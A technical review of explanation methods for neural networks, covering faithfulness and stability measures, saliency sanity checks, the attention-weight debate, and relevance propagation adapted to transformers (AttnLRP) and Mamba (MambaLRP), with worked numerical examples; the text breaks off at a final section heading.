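# Robust and reliable explanations for changing AI architectures: tests, standards and research agendas

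## What explanation methods do, and what robust and reliable mean

An explanation method produces an account of why an AI system gave a particular output. The account can be a set of scores for the entries in a loan application, a heat map over an X-ray, a diagram of the parts of a network that carry out one step of a calculation, or a paragraph that the system writes about its own answer. A modern neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters or weights, are set by automatic training. Reading millions or billions of these constants tells a person almost nothing about why one applicant got a loan and another did not, so people need a separate account.

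A clinician might use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to find the misleading feature behind an error (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The law also requires explanations of some automated decisions. All of these uses depend on the explanation being right about the model, and tests have shown that several popular methods fall short. Developers and regulators often ask for explanations that are "robust" and "reliable", but the two words cover at least five properties, and a method can have one of them without the others.

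### What the methods work from

Some methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. They change the input and record how the output changes. Most return an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed. LIME, for instance, runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP estimates each feature's average effect when added to different combinations of the others. Such methods work on almost any model, including one that an auditor can reach only through a company's interface. Their weakness is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

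Other methods read the model's internals. They may use activations, which are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, or gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if an activation or input value changed slightly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates local explanation, which accounts for a single output, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings that produce outputs in general. Sparse autoencoders and circuits come up repeatedly in current mechanistic work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active "features" out of many. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that analysts hold responsible for a behaviour.

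A language model can also write the explanation itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts these systems by whether the prediction or the explanation comes first. If the model predicts first, the answer is already fixed when it starts writing the justification. If it writes first, as many models now do with the step-by-step reasoning called chain of thought, the text at least feeds into the answer. Neither order guarantees that the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

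### The architectures in outline

What a method can read depends on the model's architecture, the design of its computation.

A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across a picture. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, and these sums form a map of where a pattern such as an edge occurs. Later layers apply filters to those maps to detect larger patterns, such as corners, textures and eventually something like a dog's ear. The last layers turn the maps into a score for each class. Because the maps keep the layout of the picture, an explanation method can project importance back onto the image as a heat map.

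The transformer is the design behind most large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers, a vector. Its attention layers move information between tokens. As Atakishiyev and colleagues set out, the layer multiplies the matrix X of token vectors by three learned weight matrices to obtain queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

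Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query vector and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one token's weights over a three-token text are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its output is 0.7 of the first value vector plus 0.2 of the second plus 0.1 of the third. Between attention layers sit feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately and hold a large share of the parameters. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It allows information to travel past an attention layer untouched, so a table of attention weights is an incomplete record of how an input reached the output.

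A mixture of experts replaces one feed-forward block with many, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the top few and combines their outputs. The model can therefore have a great many parameters but use only a fraction of them on any one token. An explanation of its output has to account for components that are active for one token and idle for the next, and for the router's choice, which is part of the reason for the output.

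State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, drop attention altogether. They read a sequence step by step and carry information forward in a state of fixed size:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ the updated state and yₜ the output. If the state were a single number and A were 0.5, an input from three steps back would keep 0.5³, or an eighth, of its original weight. Mamba makes the update depend on the current input, so the model can keep some tokens and let others fade. The model never computes a table of token-to-token weights, so a method that needs one cannot be applied directly.

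Recurrent depth changes how a model uses extra computation on a hard problem. A model that uses chain of thought generates more text. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) instead describes applying the same block of layers repeatedly without adding tokens. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) summarises a larger instance, in which Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, on 800 billion tokens and ran its block up to 50 times per output, so that its effective computation matched that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Each loop requires another full pass through the block. The intermediate steps are activations, so an overseer who relied on reading the written reasoning has no text to read.

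### Five properties under two words

For example, a bank's model refuses a loan, and the stated reason is "short credit history". The explanation is faithful if the short history drove the score. It is stable if a nearly identical file, or a second run on the same file, produces nearly the same reason. It resists manipulation if the bank cannot make "short credit history" appear as the reason when the model actually relies on the applicant's postcode. It is reproducible if two competent auditors, each using defensible settings, get the same reason. The method transfers if it still works after the bank replaces its model with a transformer.

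None of these five properties implies another. For example, a method can give the same wrong reason every time, to every auditor and on every architecture, so most discussions put faithfulness first. Faithfulness is also the hardest of the five to check, partly because people mistake something else for it.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Later work has mostly adopted this distinction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because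 the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better results for users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were arbitrary and did not reflect the model's reasoning.

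In experiments, the explanations that best match human judgment are not always the most faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, and compared several ways of scoring words. Attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME did better on two measures of faithfulness on all seven. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and LIME scored 0.280, yet removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found no correlation between human agreement and faithfulness in three language models (below 0.04 in size in every case). With about 400 examples per model, it could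 have missed a weak correlation, though not a strong one.

### Measuring faithfulness without a ground truth

A model's predictions can usually be checked against known answers, such as whether a tumour was malignant. Explanations usually cannot, because checking them would require a correct account of the model's reasoning, which is what the explanation method is supposed to supply. Suppose a heat map indicates that a bird classifier relied on the sky. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that the map may be wrong, or it may be right and the classifier flawed, and that a person cannot tell which by inspection. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model or dataset whose logic they know in advance, but a method that works there may not work on a model whose logic is unknown. Comparing explanations with evidence marked by people is a poor substitute,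 because a model may rely on different evidence than a person would.

So researchers measure proxies. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that proposed measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly concern faithfulness, which they call fidelity. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score. Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to attributions, but only two have direct support in the literature for use on natural-language explanations.

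The best-known proxies delete words. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for an explanation that picks out a set of words r from an input x. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives to its predicted class:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence fell when the chosen words were removed, so those words mattered. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite the name, because it means the model is nearly as confident with only the chosen words as with the whole text. Suppose a model gives the review "excellent, not dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "excellent" and another highlights "not". The model's scores on the shortened texts are as follows (the figures are invented).

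| Highlighted word | m(word alone) | m(text without it) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| not | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

The explanation that highlights "excellent" scores higher on sufficiency, because that word alone is enough to produce the verdict. The explanation that highlights "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing that word leaves "excellent, dull". Both scores are correct, but they rank the explanations in opposite order. The problem is that all tests of this kind rest on an assumption, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that the parts of an input contribute independently, and "not" and "dull" do not.

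Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three standard measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how the model's score changes as its inputs are altered. If a feature has an attribution of 2 and the tester lowers its value by 0.1, the predicted drop in the score is 0.2; if the score drops by 0.5, the squared error is 0.09. In their analysis, the measures differ in which altered inputs they compare, which model response they count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle any of these choices. An auditor's choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation scores best, and the auditor has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

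Even a single measure can give different results depending on how words are removed. Deletion leaves broken text. In an illustration from Basu and Chakraborty, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and as 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. An empty input scores 0.50, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 per cent, of the signal. If the tester fills the gaps with words from other texts instead, the score is 0.61 and the preserved share falls to 39 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty then compared the two methods on seven language models and four tasks, measuring how often an explanation beat random words. The largest gap was for one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where attention-based explanations beat random words 86.4 per cent of the time under deletion and 42.6 per cent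 under replacement. Switching methods moved only 5 of the 28 attention results across the study's threshold for positive evidence.

In 18 of 56 English settings that used deletion, the explanation did worse than randomly chosen words. Raw scores don't show this, because a high comprehensiveness score can simply mean that the model copes badly with damaged text, whichever words are removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one whose scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes, within a stated tolerance, on a model trained on inputs changed in that way. By that definition, a deletion test on an ordinary model is invalid. Basu and Chakraborty object to a similar proposal because retraining produces a different model, and an auditor wants to know about the deployed one. They recommend reporting results for both kinds of removal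 and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

Proxies used to evaluate written explanations agree no better. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to explanations from four language models on a set of commonsense questions. The measures gave opposite results in 48 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 36 per cent for one model to 54 per cent for another. Sun found that training a model to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently raise its scores on others.

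Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, and a strict yes-or-no standard will reject every method. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, stated for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. Such a grade is only as good as the proxy used to measure faithfulness, but users can see where the evidence applies.

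### Stability, and why constancy alone is no merit

Stability is easier to measure, since it compares explanations with one another and needs no answer key. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, adapted a notion from calculus, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Write E(x) for the attribution scores that a method gives to input x. The local estimate is

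L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

The bars stand for straight-line distance. For example, an input at (1.00, 2.00) and a neighbour at (1.03, 2.04) are 0.05 apart. If the attributions move from (0.60, 0.30) to (0.30, 0.70), a distance of 0.50, the ratio is 10. A steadier method whose attributions moved by only 0.005 would have a ratio of 0.1. L(x) is the largest ratio in the neighbourhood, or in practice the largest that a limited search can find. No particular value counts as good in itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the figure only to compare methods. In one example of a high value, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heat map changed markedly.

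The explanation in that case looks faulty because it changed while the model's output stayed the same. If the output had changed too, a change in the explanation would have been reasonable. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore offers a version of its stability measure that divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the same issue with a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and more on some images than on others. A developer looking for faults needs an explanation that includes the noise and is as erratic as the model, but someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images may prefer one that leaves the noise out.

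A stability score alone can give top marks to an explanation method that conveys no useful information. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index equal to 1 / (1 + drift), where drift is the average change in an explanation under small, ordinary disturbances: noise in the input, duplicated features (a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit), an updated model, or a gradual shift in the data. The paper also tests an "explainer" that returns the same scores for every input. Its drift over time is zero, so its index is a perfect 1, but features chosen by its scores were essentially useless for prediction. A common gradient-based method had a poor index of 0.21, yet the features it selected accounted for 87 per cent of the variation. Another method in the comparison has zero drift by construction, so its perfect stability scores are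 weak evidence in its favour. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient.

When a model changes, a faithful explanation may have to change too, even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model computes twice the value of feature A, and a retrained version computes twice the value of feature B. If A and B are equal in every record so far, the two versions agree on every prediction, but a faithful explanation must switch from A to B because the computation did. The switch matters once a record arrives in which A and B differ. An index that penalises changes in explanation between versions with similar predictions would give the faithful method a lower score. So would a test built on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Other tests scramble a model's weights and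 check that the explanation changes. A method that passes only the tests for constancy may be describing the input or the data rather than the model.

### Manipulation, reproducibility and transfer

Stability concerns ordinary variation, whereas resistance to manipulation concerns a person who wants a particular explanation to appear and who may control the input, the model or the test. Attention weights, which text classifiers already used before the transformer, are an early example of this risk. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes experiments in which Jain and Wallace constructed alternative weights that highlighted quite different words but barely changed the model's output. Someone with a motive could choose among such patterns. Evaluation scores can be manipulated too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which researchers inflated sufficiency and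 comprehensiveness scores without changing the predictions or the explanations. A good score that a developer reports for its own system is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from an independent tester.

Explanations can fail to reproduce even when everyone acts in good faith. An analyst must choose how to remove a feature, how many features to report and which examples to use, and each choice may have several defensible options. *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that circuit explanations do not survive such choices. The choice of model can also change the explanation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) repeats one training procedure under different acceptable settings and examines whether the resulting attributions amount to one explanation or several, and whether their average describes any of the individual models. These attributions could differ while each is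 faithful to its own model. An auditor who sees two explanations disagree therefore has to find out whether the disagreement comes from the analysts' choices or from differences between the models.

New architectures make transfer difficult because many explanation methods assume a particular design. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace a transformer's output back to its input tokens. On text, it gave better results than raw attention weights. Mondal and Jagtap report that in image transformers it often produces noisy maps that look much the same whichever class the model predicts, because it ignores the contributions of the skip connections (the additions that form the residual stream) and the non-linear steps. State-space models lack even the attention tables that the method multiplies.

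## Saliency and relevance maps, from image classifiers to Mamba

Attention rollout belongs to a large family of methods that trace a model's output back through the network and score each pixel or word. The family began with convolutional image classifiers. Researchers later adapted it to transformers and then to Mamba, and each time had to write new rules for operations that the earlier networks lacked.

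### Gradients, and the path from a baseline

The simplest map is the gradient itself. If z is the model's score for a class and xᵤ is the value of pixel u, then

saliency of u = ∂z / ∂xᵤ

A large gradient means a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value to estimate how much the pixel contributed.

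A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Suppose a score rises in step with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map gives no importance to the one input that the score depends on. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual input:

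IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the score. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b). They also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function by different steps get the same map. However, the analyst has to choose a baseline, and that choice affects the map. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even where darkness is the evidence.

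### Randomised weights and randomised labels

A convincing outline of the object in a photograph doesn't show that a heat map explains the classifier, because an edge detector also outlines objects without using the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that depends on its learning should change. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

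Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive signals flow backwards, failed because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge because both multiply by the pixel values, so the outline of the object stayed visible whatever happened to the weights.

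Three later papers criticised the tests. Sundararajan and Taly argued in 2018 that integrated gradients seemed to fail on images of handwritten digits because the evaluation ignored the signs of the attributions and counted black background pixels, which score zero by construction. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task confounded the results. They reasoned that if the object is the only thing in the picture a network could respond to, maps from a trained and a scrambled network will look alike even if the method is sound. Binder and colleagues, who include several developers of relevance propagation, showed in 2023 that uninformative noise can score very well on the parameter test. They also showed that strongly active channels tend to stay influential after the layers above them are randomised, so a correct map should keep some of its old appearance.

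Despite these criticisms, a map that does not change at all when the upper layers are destroyed is still a serious warning, because those layers decide between the classes. The criticisms leave much less support for ranking methods by how much their maps change.

### The dispute over attention weights

Text classifiers with attention compute a weight for each word, so they seemed to need no separate explanation method. In 2019 Jain and Wallace set two conditions for treating those weights as an explanation. Mondal and Jagtap summarise them as consistency, meaning that attention should agree with other measures of importance, and exclusivity, meaning that no very different set of weights should lead to the same prediction. Across several language tasks, the weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores. Jain and Wallace also searched, one text at a time, for very different weights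 that barely changed the output, and they usually found some.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights using parameters shared across all texts. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model, accuracy hardly fell on some datasets, so attention could not have explained much there. They also trained adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, which proved harder than altering the weights one text at a time. They then gave both sets of weights to a much simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this model and the adversarial ones worked poorly, which suggests that the original weights had captured meaningful information about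 the words.

The two papers are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights are not the only possible account of an output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary. Neither paper showed that the weights are faithful to the model's computation. Most of these experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which are much simpler than transformers with dozens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as an echo of the earlier arguments over saliency maps.

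### Relevance propagation in a linear layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the model's output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to find the contributions of single pixels in image classifiers. Its central rule is conservation. If Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer and Rᵢ that of unit i in the layer below, then

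Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = f(x)

Nothing should appear or vanish on the way down, so the scores at the input add up to the output. Conservation fixes only the total. A linear layer also supplies a natural way to divide it, because its output is a sum and each term of the sum belongs to one input:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ] Rⱼ

In this example, two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, feed two outputs. Output a has weights 3 and 4, so its value is 6 + 4 = 10. Output b has weights 1 and −1, so its value is 2 − 1 = 1. From the layer above, a has received relevance of 5 and b has received relevance of 2.

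| | From a (relevance 5) | From b (relevance 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 6/10 × 5 = 3 | 2/1 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| x₂ = 1 | 4/10 × 5 = 2 | −1/1 × 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The total is still 7. The second input ends with zero because its positive contribution to a and its negative contribution to b cancel. A zero on the map therefore does not mean that the network made no use of the input.

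Output b also shows a numerical weakness. Its two terms nearly cancel, and dividing by their small sum inflates both shares. Practitioners therefore add a small constant ε to the absolute value of the denominator. With ε = 0.25, b would send back 3.2 and −1.6, which add up to 1.6, and the constant would absorb the other 0.4. A larger ε makes the map steadier but loses more relevance. Bias terms, the constants that many layers add to their sums, absorb relevance in a similar way.

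### Why a product has no natural split

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a purely linear network this procedure gives the same scores as leave-one-out, which removes each input in turn and records how far the output falls. The scores no longer match when inputs are multiplied together. If the output is 2 × 3 = 6, both inputs contribute to the same term. Conservation requires only that their shares add up to 6, so 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 0 and 6 are all allowed. Removing either input reduces the output to zero, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 6. Gradient × input gives the same scores, which add up to 12, twice the output.

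Splitting relevance equally between two multiplied factors is the obvious convention, and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same split. With three factors, however, the result depends on the order of multiplication. You et al. compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 in two ways. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last factor receives half of the 24 and the other two receive a quarter each, so the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, but their explanations differ. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) avoids splitting by assigning relevance to pairs of units, but this makes the explanation much larger and harder to read.

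### Transformers and AttnLRP

Convolutional classifiers consist mostly of weighted sums and simple activation functions, and they rarely multiply one signal by another. Transformers do this often. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by values. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proves that the standard rule for propagating relevance conserves the total when a layer adds two signals but not when it multiplies them, because each factor then receives the whole amount. Its method rescales the results to restore the total.

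Softmax causes a different difficulty because it returns equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not depend on the input. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) approximates softmax with a linear function and divides the constant term equally among the inputs. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report that most methods that enforce strict conservation on softmax in this way can become numerically unstable.

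Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, also broke the rule. Doubling the vector barely changes the output, so a straight-line approximation at the actual input attributes almost nothing to that input. Nearly all the relevance goes to the constant term, whose share is Var / (Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the vector and ε is a tiny number.

Some early versions did not try to cover the whole network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), for example, used LRP only to rank attention heads, without tracing relevance back to the input words. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a more complete fix, now known as CP-LRP. It treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants, so the problematic operations become linear and relevance is conserved again. All the relevance then flows through the values, and none reaches the queries and keys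 that determined where the model attended. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early implementations also left out the feed-forward layers.

AttnLRP keeps the treatment of normalisation and sends relevance through the attention weights too. Imagine an attention layer that reads two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. The method first divides the sum, 3 to the first token's term and 2 to the second's. It then halves each product, so the attention weights receive 1.5 and 1, and the values receive the same. For softmax it uses

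Rᵢ(score) = scoreᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where sᵢ is the weight and the R values in the brackets are the relevances that reached the weights. The first score gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41. The minus sign is right: raising that score would shift attention from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. The second score is zero and gets zero. The remaining 2.91 goes to a hidden constant, which Achtibat and colleagues count as conserved because it stands for the part of softmax that does not depend on the input. The halves that went to the values continue downwards through ordinary linear layers.

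To measure faithfulness, they removed features from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and took the area between the two resulting curves. For Llama 2 predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. The gap was wider on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model whose router adds further softmax steps and products. When Mixtral answered questions, the token ranked most relevant fell within the correct answer 96 per cent of the time for AttnLRP and 50 per cent for CP-LRP. This second test measures plausibility, because it compares the ranking with a passage that people had marked, which the model may not have relied on.

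The new attention rules accounted for little of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP on image transformers. AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP 2.53, but CP-LRP rose to 6.06 once Achtibat and colleagues gave it the same noise-reducing rule for linear layers. That rule favours positive contributions and has a setting that the analyst must tune for each image transformer.

The method also assigns relevance to units inside the network, which researchers can check by intervening on them. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant units was a neuron that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model completed a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The example supports the claim that the neurons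 matter, though the amplification was strong and a single prompt is little evidence of how often the method ranks units correctly.

### A conflict between two tests of AttnLRP

You and colleagues tested the ambiguity of products on small attention networks without softmax, where multiplications can be reordered without changing the function. The two orderings shared all their weights and classified handwritten digits identically, yet AttnLRP's maps for them correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical maps, as its definition guarantees, but those maps correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore give the same map for both orderings without matching the effects of removing features.

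Next, You and colleagues compared methods on BERT, an older transformer, using film reviews. On short reviews, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. On long reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from skipping softmax in the middle and later layers. They suggest that a straight-line approximation misses the large effect of removing a token outright.

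The reference standard behind these figures is open to question, so they do not clearly overturn those of Achtibat and colleagues. On the curve-based measure, which removes many words in sequence, leave-one-out scored 0.78 on short reviews and AttnLRP scored 0.83. On long reviews the gap was far larger, with scores of 3.14 and 6.36. Removing one word at a time misses redundancy. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may change nothing. An analyst therefore has more reason to prefer CP-LRP for estimating the effect of removing a single word than for ranking words to remove together. The study by You and colleagues tested only BERT and toy networks, so the comparison remains open for current language models.

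### Mamba and MambaLRP

Mamba has no attention softmax, but the problem of products recurs elsewhere in its architecture. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started with gradient × input, which counts as a basic form of LRP, checked each component for conservation, and found that three failed.

SiLU, Mamba's activation function, computes y = x · σ(x), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The input x appears in both factors. At x = 1 the output is 0.731, but gradient × input assigns the input a relevance of 0.928, which is 0.197 more than the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold σ(x) constant during the backward pass, so the input's relevance is 0.731, equal to the output.

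Gradient × input fails on the selective state update, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, for a similar reason, because the current input also sets Aₜ and Bₜ. In a simplified case where the previous state is zero and B equals x, an input of 3 gives a state of 3 × 3 = 9, but gradient × input gives 18. Holding B fixed at 3 when taking the gradient gives the correct value of 9. This fix treats the model as an ordinary state-space model with fixed parameters for that one input.

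Finally, each Mamba block multiplies the output of the state-space part by a gate that also depends on the input. If the two signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but the backward pass returns a total of 12. The repair treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the total back to 6 and splits it equally between the two signals.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out one repair at a time to see which mattered. They measured faithfulness with the same kind of removal curves, on film reviews and on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

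| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant instead of split | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the state-update repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

In the fourth row, holding the gate constant conserves relevance, because all of it flows through the other signal, yet this scored lower than leaving the doubling in place. Conservation rules out some bad maps but doesn't identify a good one, so the choice of split still has to be tested by experiment.

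The repair that helped MambaLRP most, holding Aₜ and Bₜ constant, leaves out a token's influence on what the model keeps and forgets, and that selection is Mamba's distinctive feature. A word such as "ignore" might matter mainly because it makes the model discard the text around it, and the map cannot directly credit the word for that effect.

Similar measurements now exist for one family of methods on three models. Scores can be compared only within a column, because the models and implementations differ.

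| Method | Image transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Vision Mamba, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −3.49 | 2.427 |
| Earlier LRP variant | 2.53 | 7.85 | 2.548 |
| AttnLRP or MambaLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 4.715 |

Gradient × input did no better than chance on Vision Mamba, and attention rollout did much worse than chance on Llama 2, so a method's record on one architecture was a poor guide to its record on another. (Mamba has no attention tables, so researchers derive a substitute by rewriting the state update.) The bottom row deserves some caution because AttnLRP and MambaLRP were scored by their own developers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the score they report to choose among eight ways of applying their rules to Vision Mamba.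 The worst of the eight still scored 4.196, well above the best rival's 2.676, so that choice cannot account for the lead.

### Relevance propagation since 2024

Writing new rules for every architecture is slow. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method meant to avoid this. It passes relevance from node to node through the graph of elementary operations that standard software records whenever a network runs. When a step needs information from further down the graph, the algorithm stores the necessary calculations as a "promise" and completes them later. A new architecture built from familiar operations should then need no rules of its own. The ambiguity that You and colleagues found still applies, though, because two graphs that group the same multiplications differently can produce different maps.

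*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method for Mamba, LaTIM, which breaks the state update down token by token. Its developers found its maps more informative than MambaLRP's on translation and retrieval tasks, although they still had to use an approximation because of SiLU. Researchers now also use relevance scores to change a model's outputs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) traces relevance back to image and text tokens while a model is running to reduce false statements. Its rules closely resemble AttnLRP's, with a stabilised rule for linear layers, a separate one for softmax and a split for the products inside attention.

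### Maps compared with human gaze

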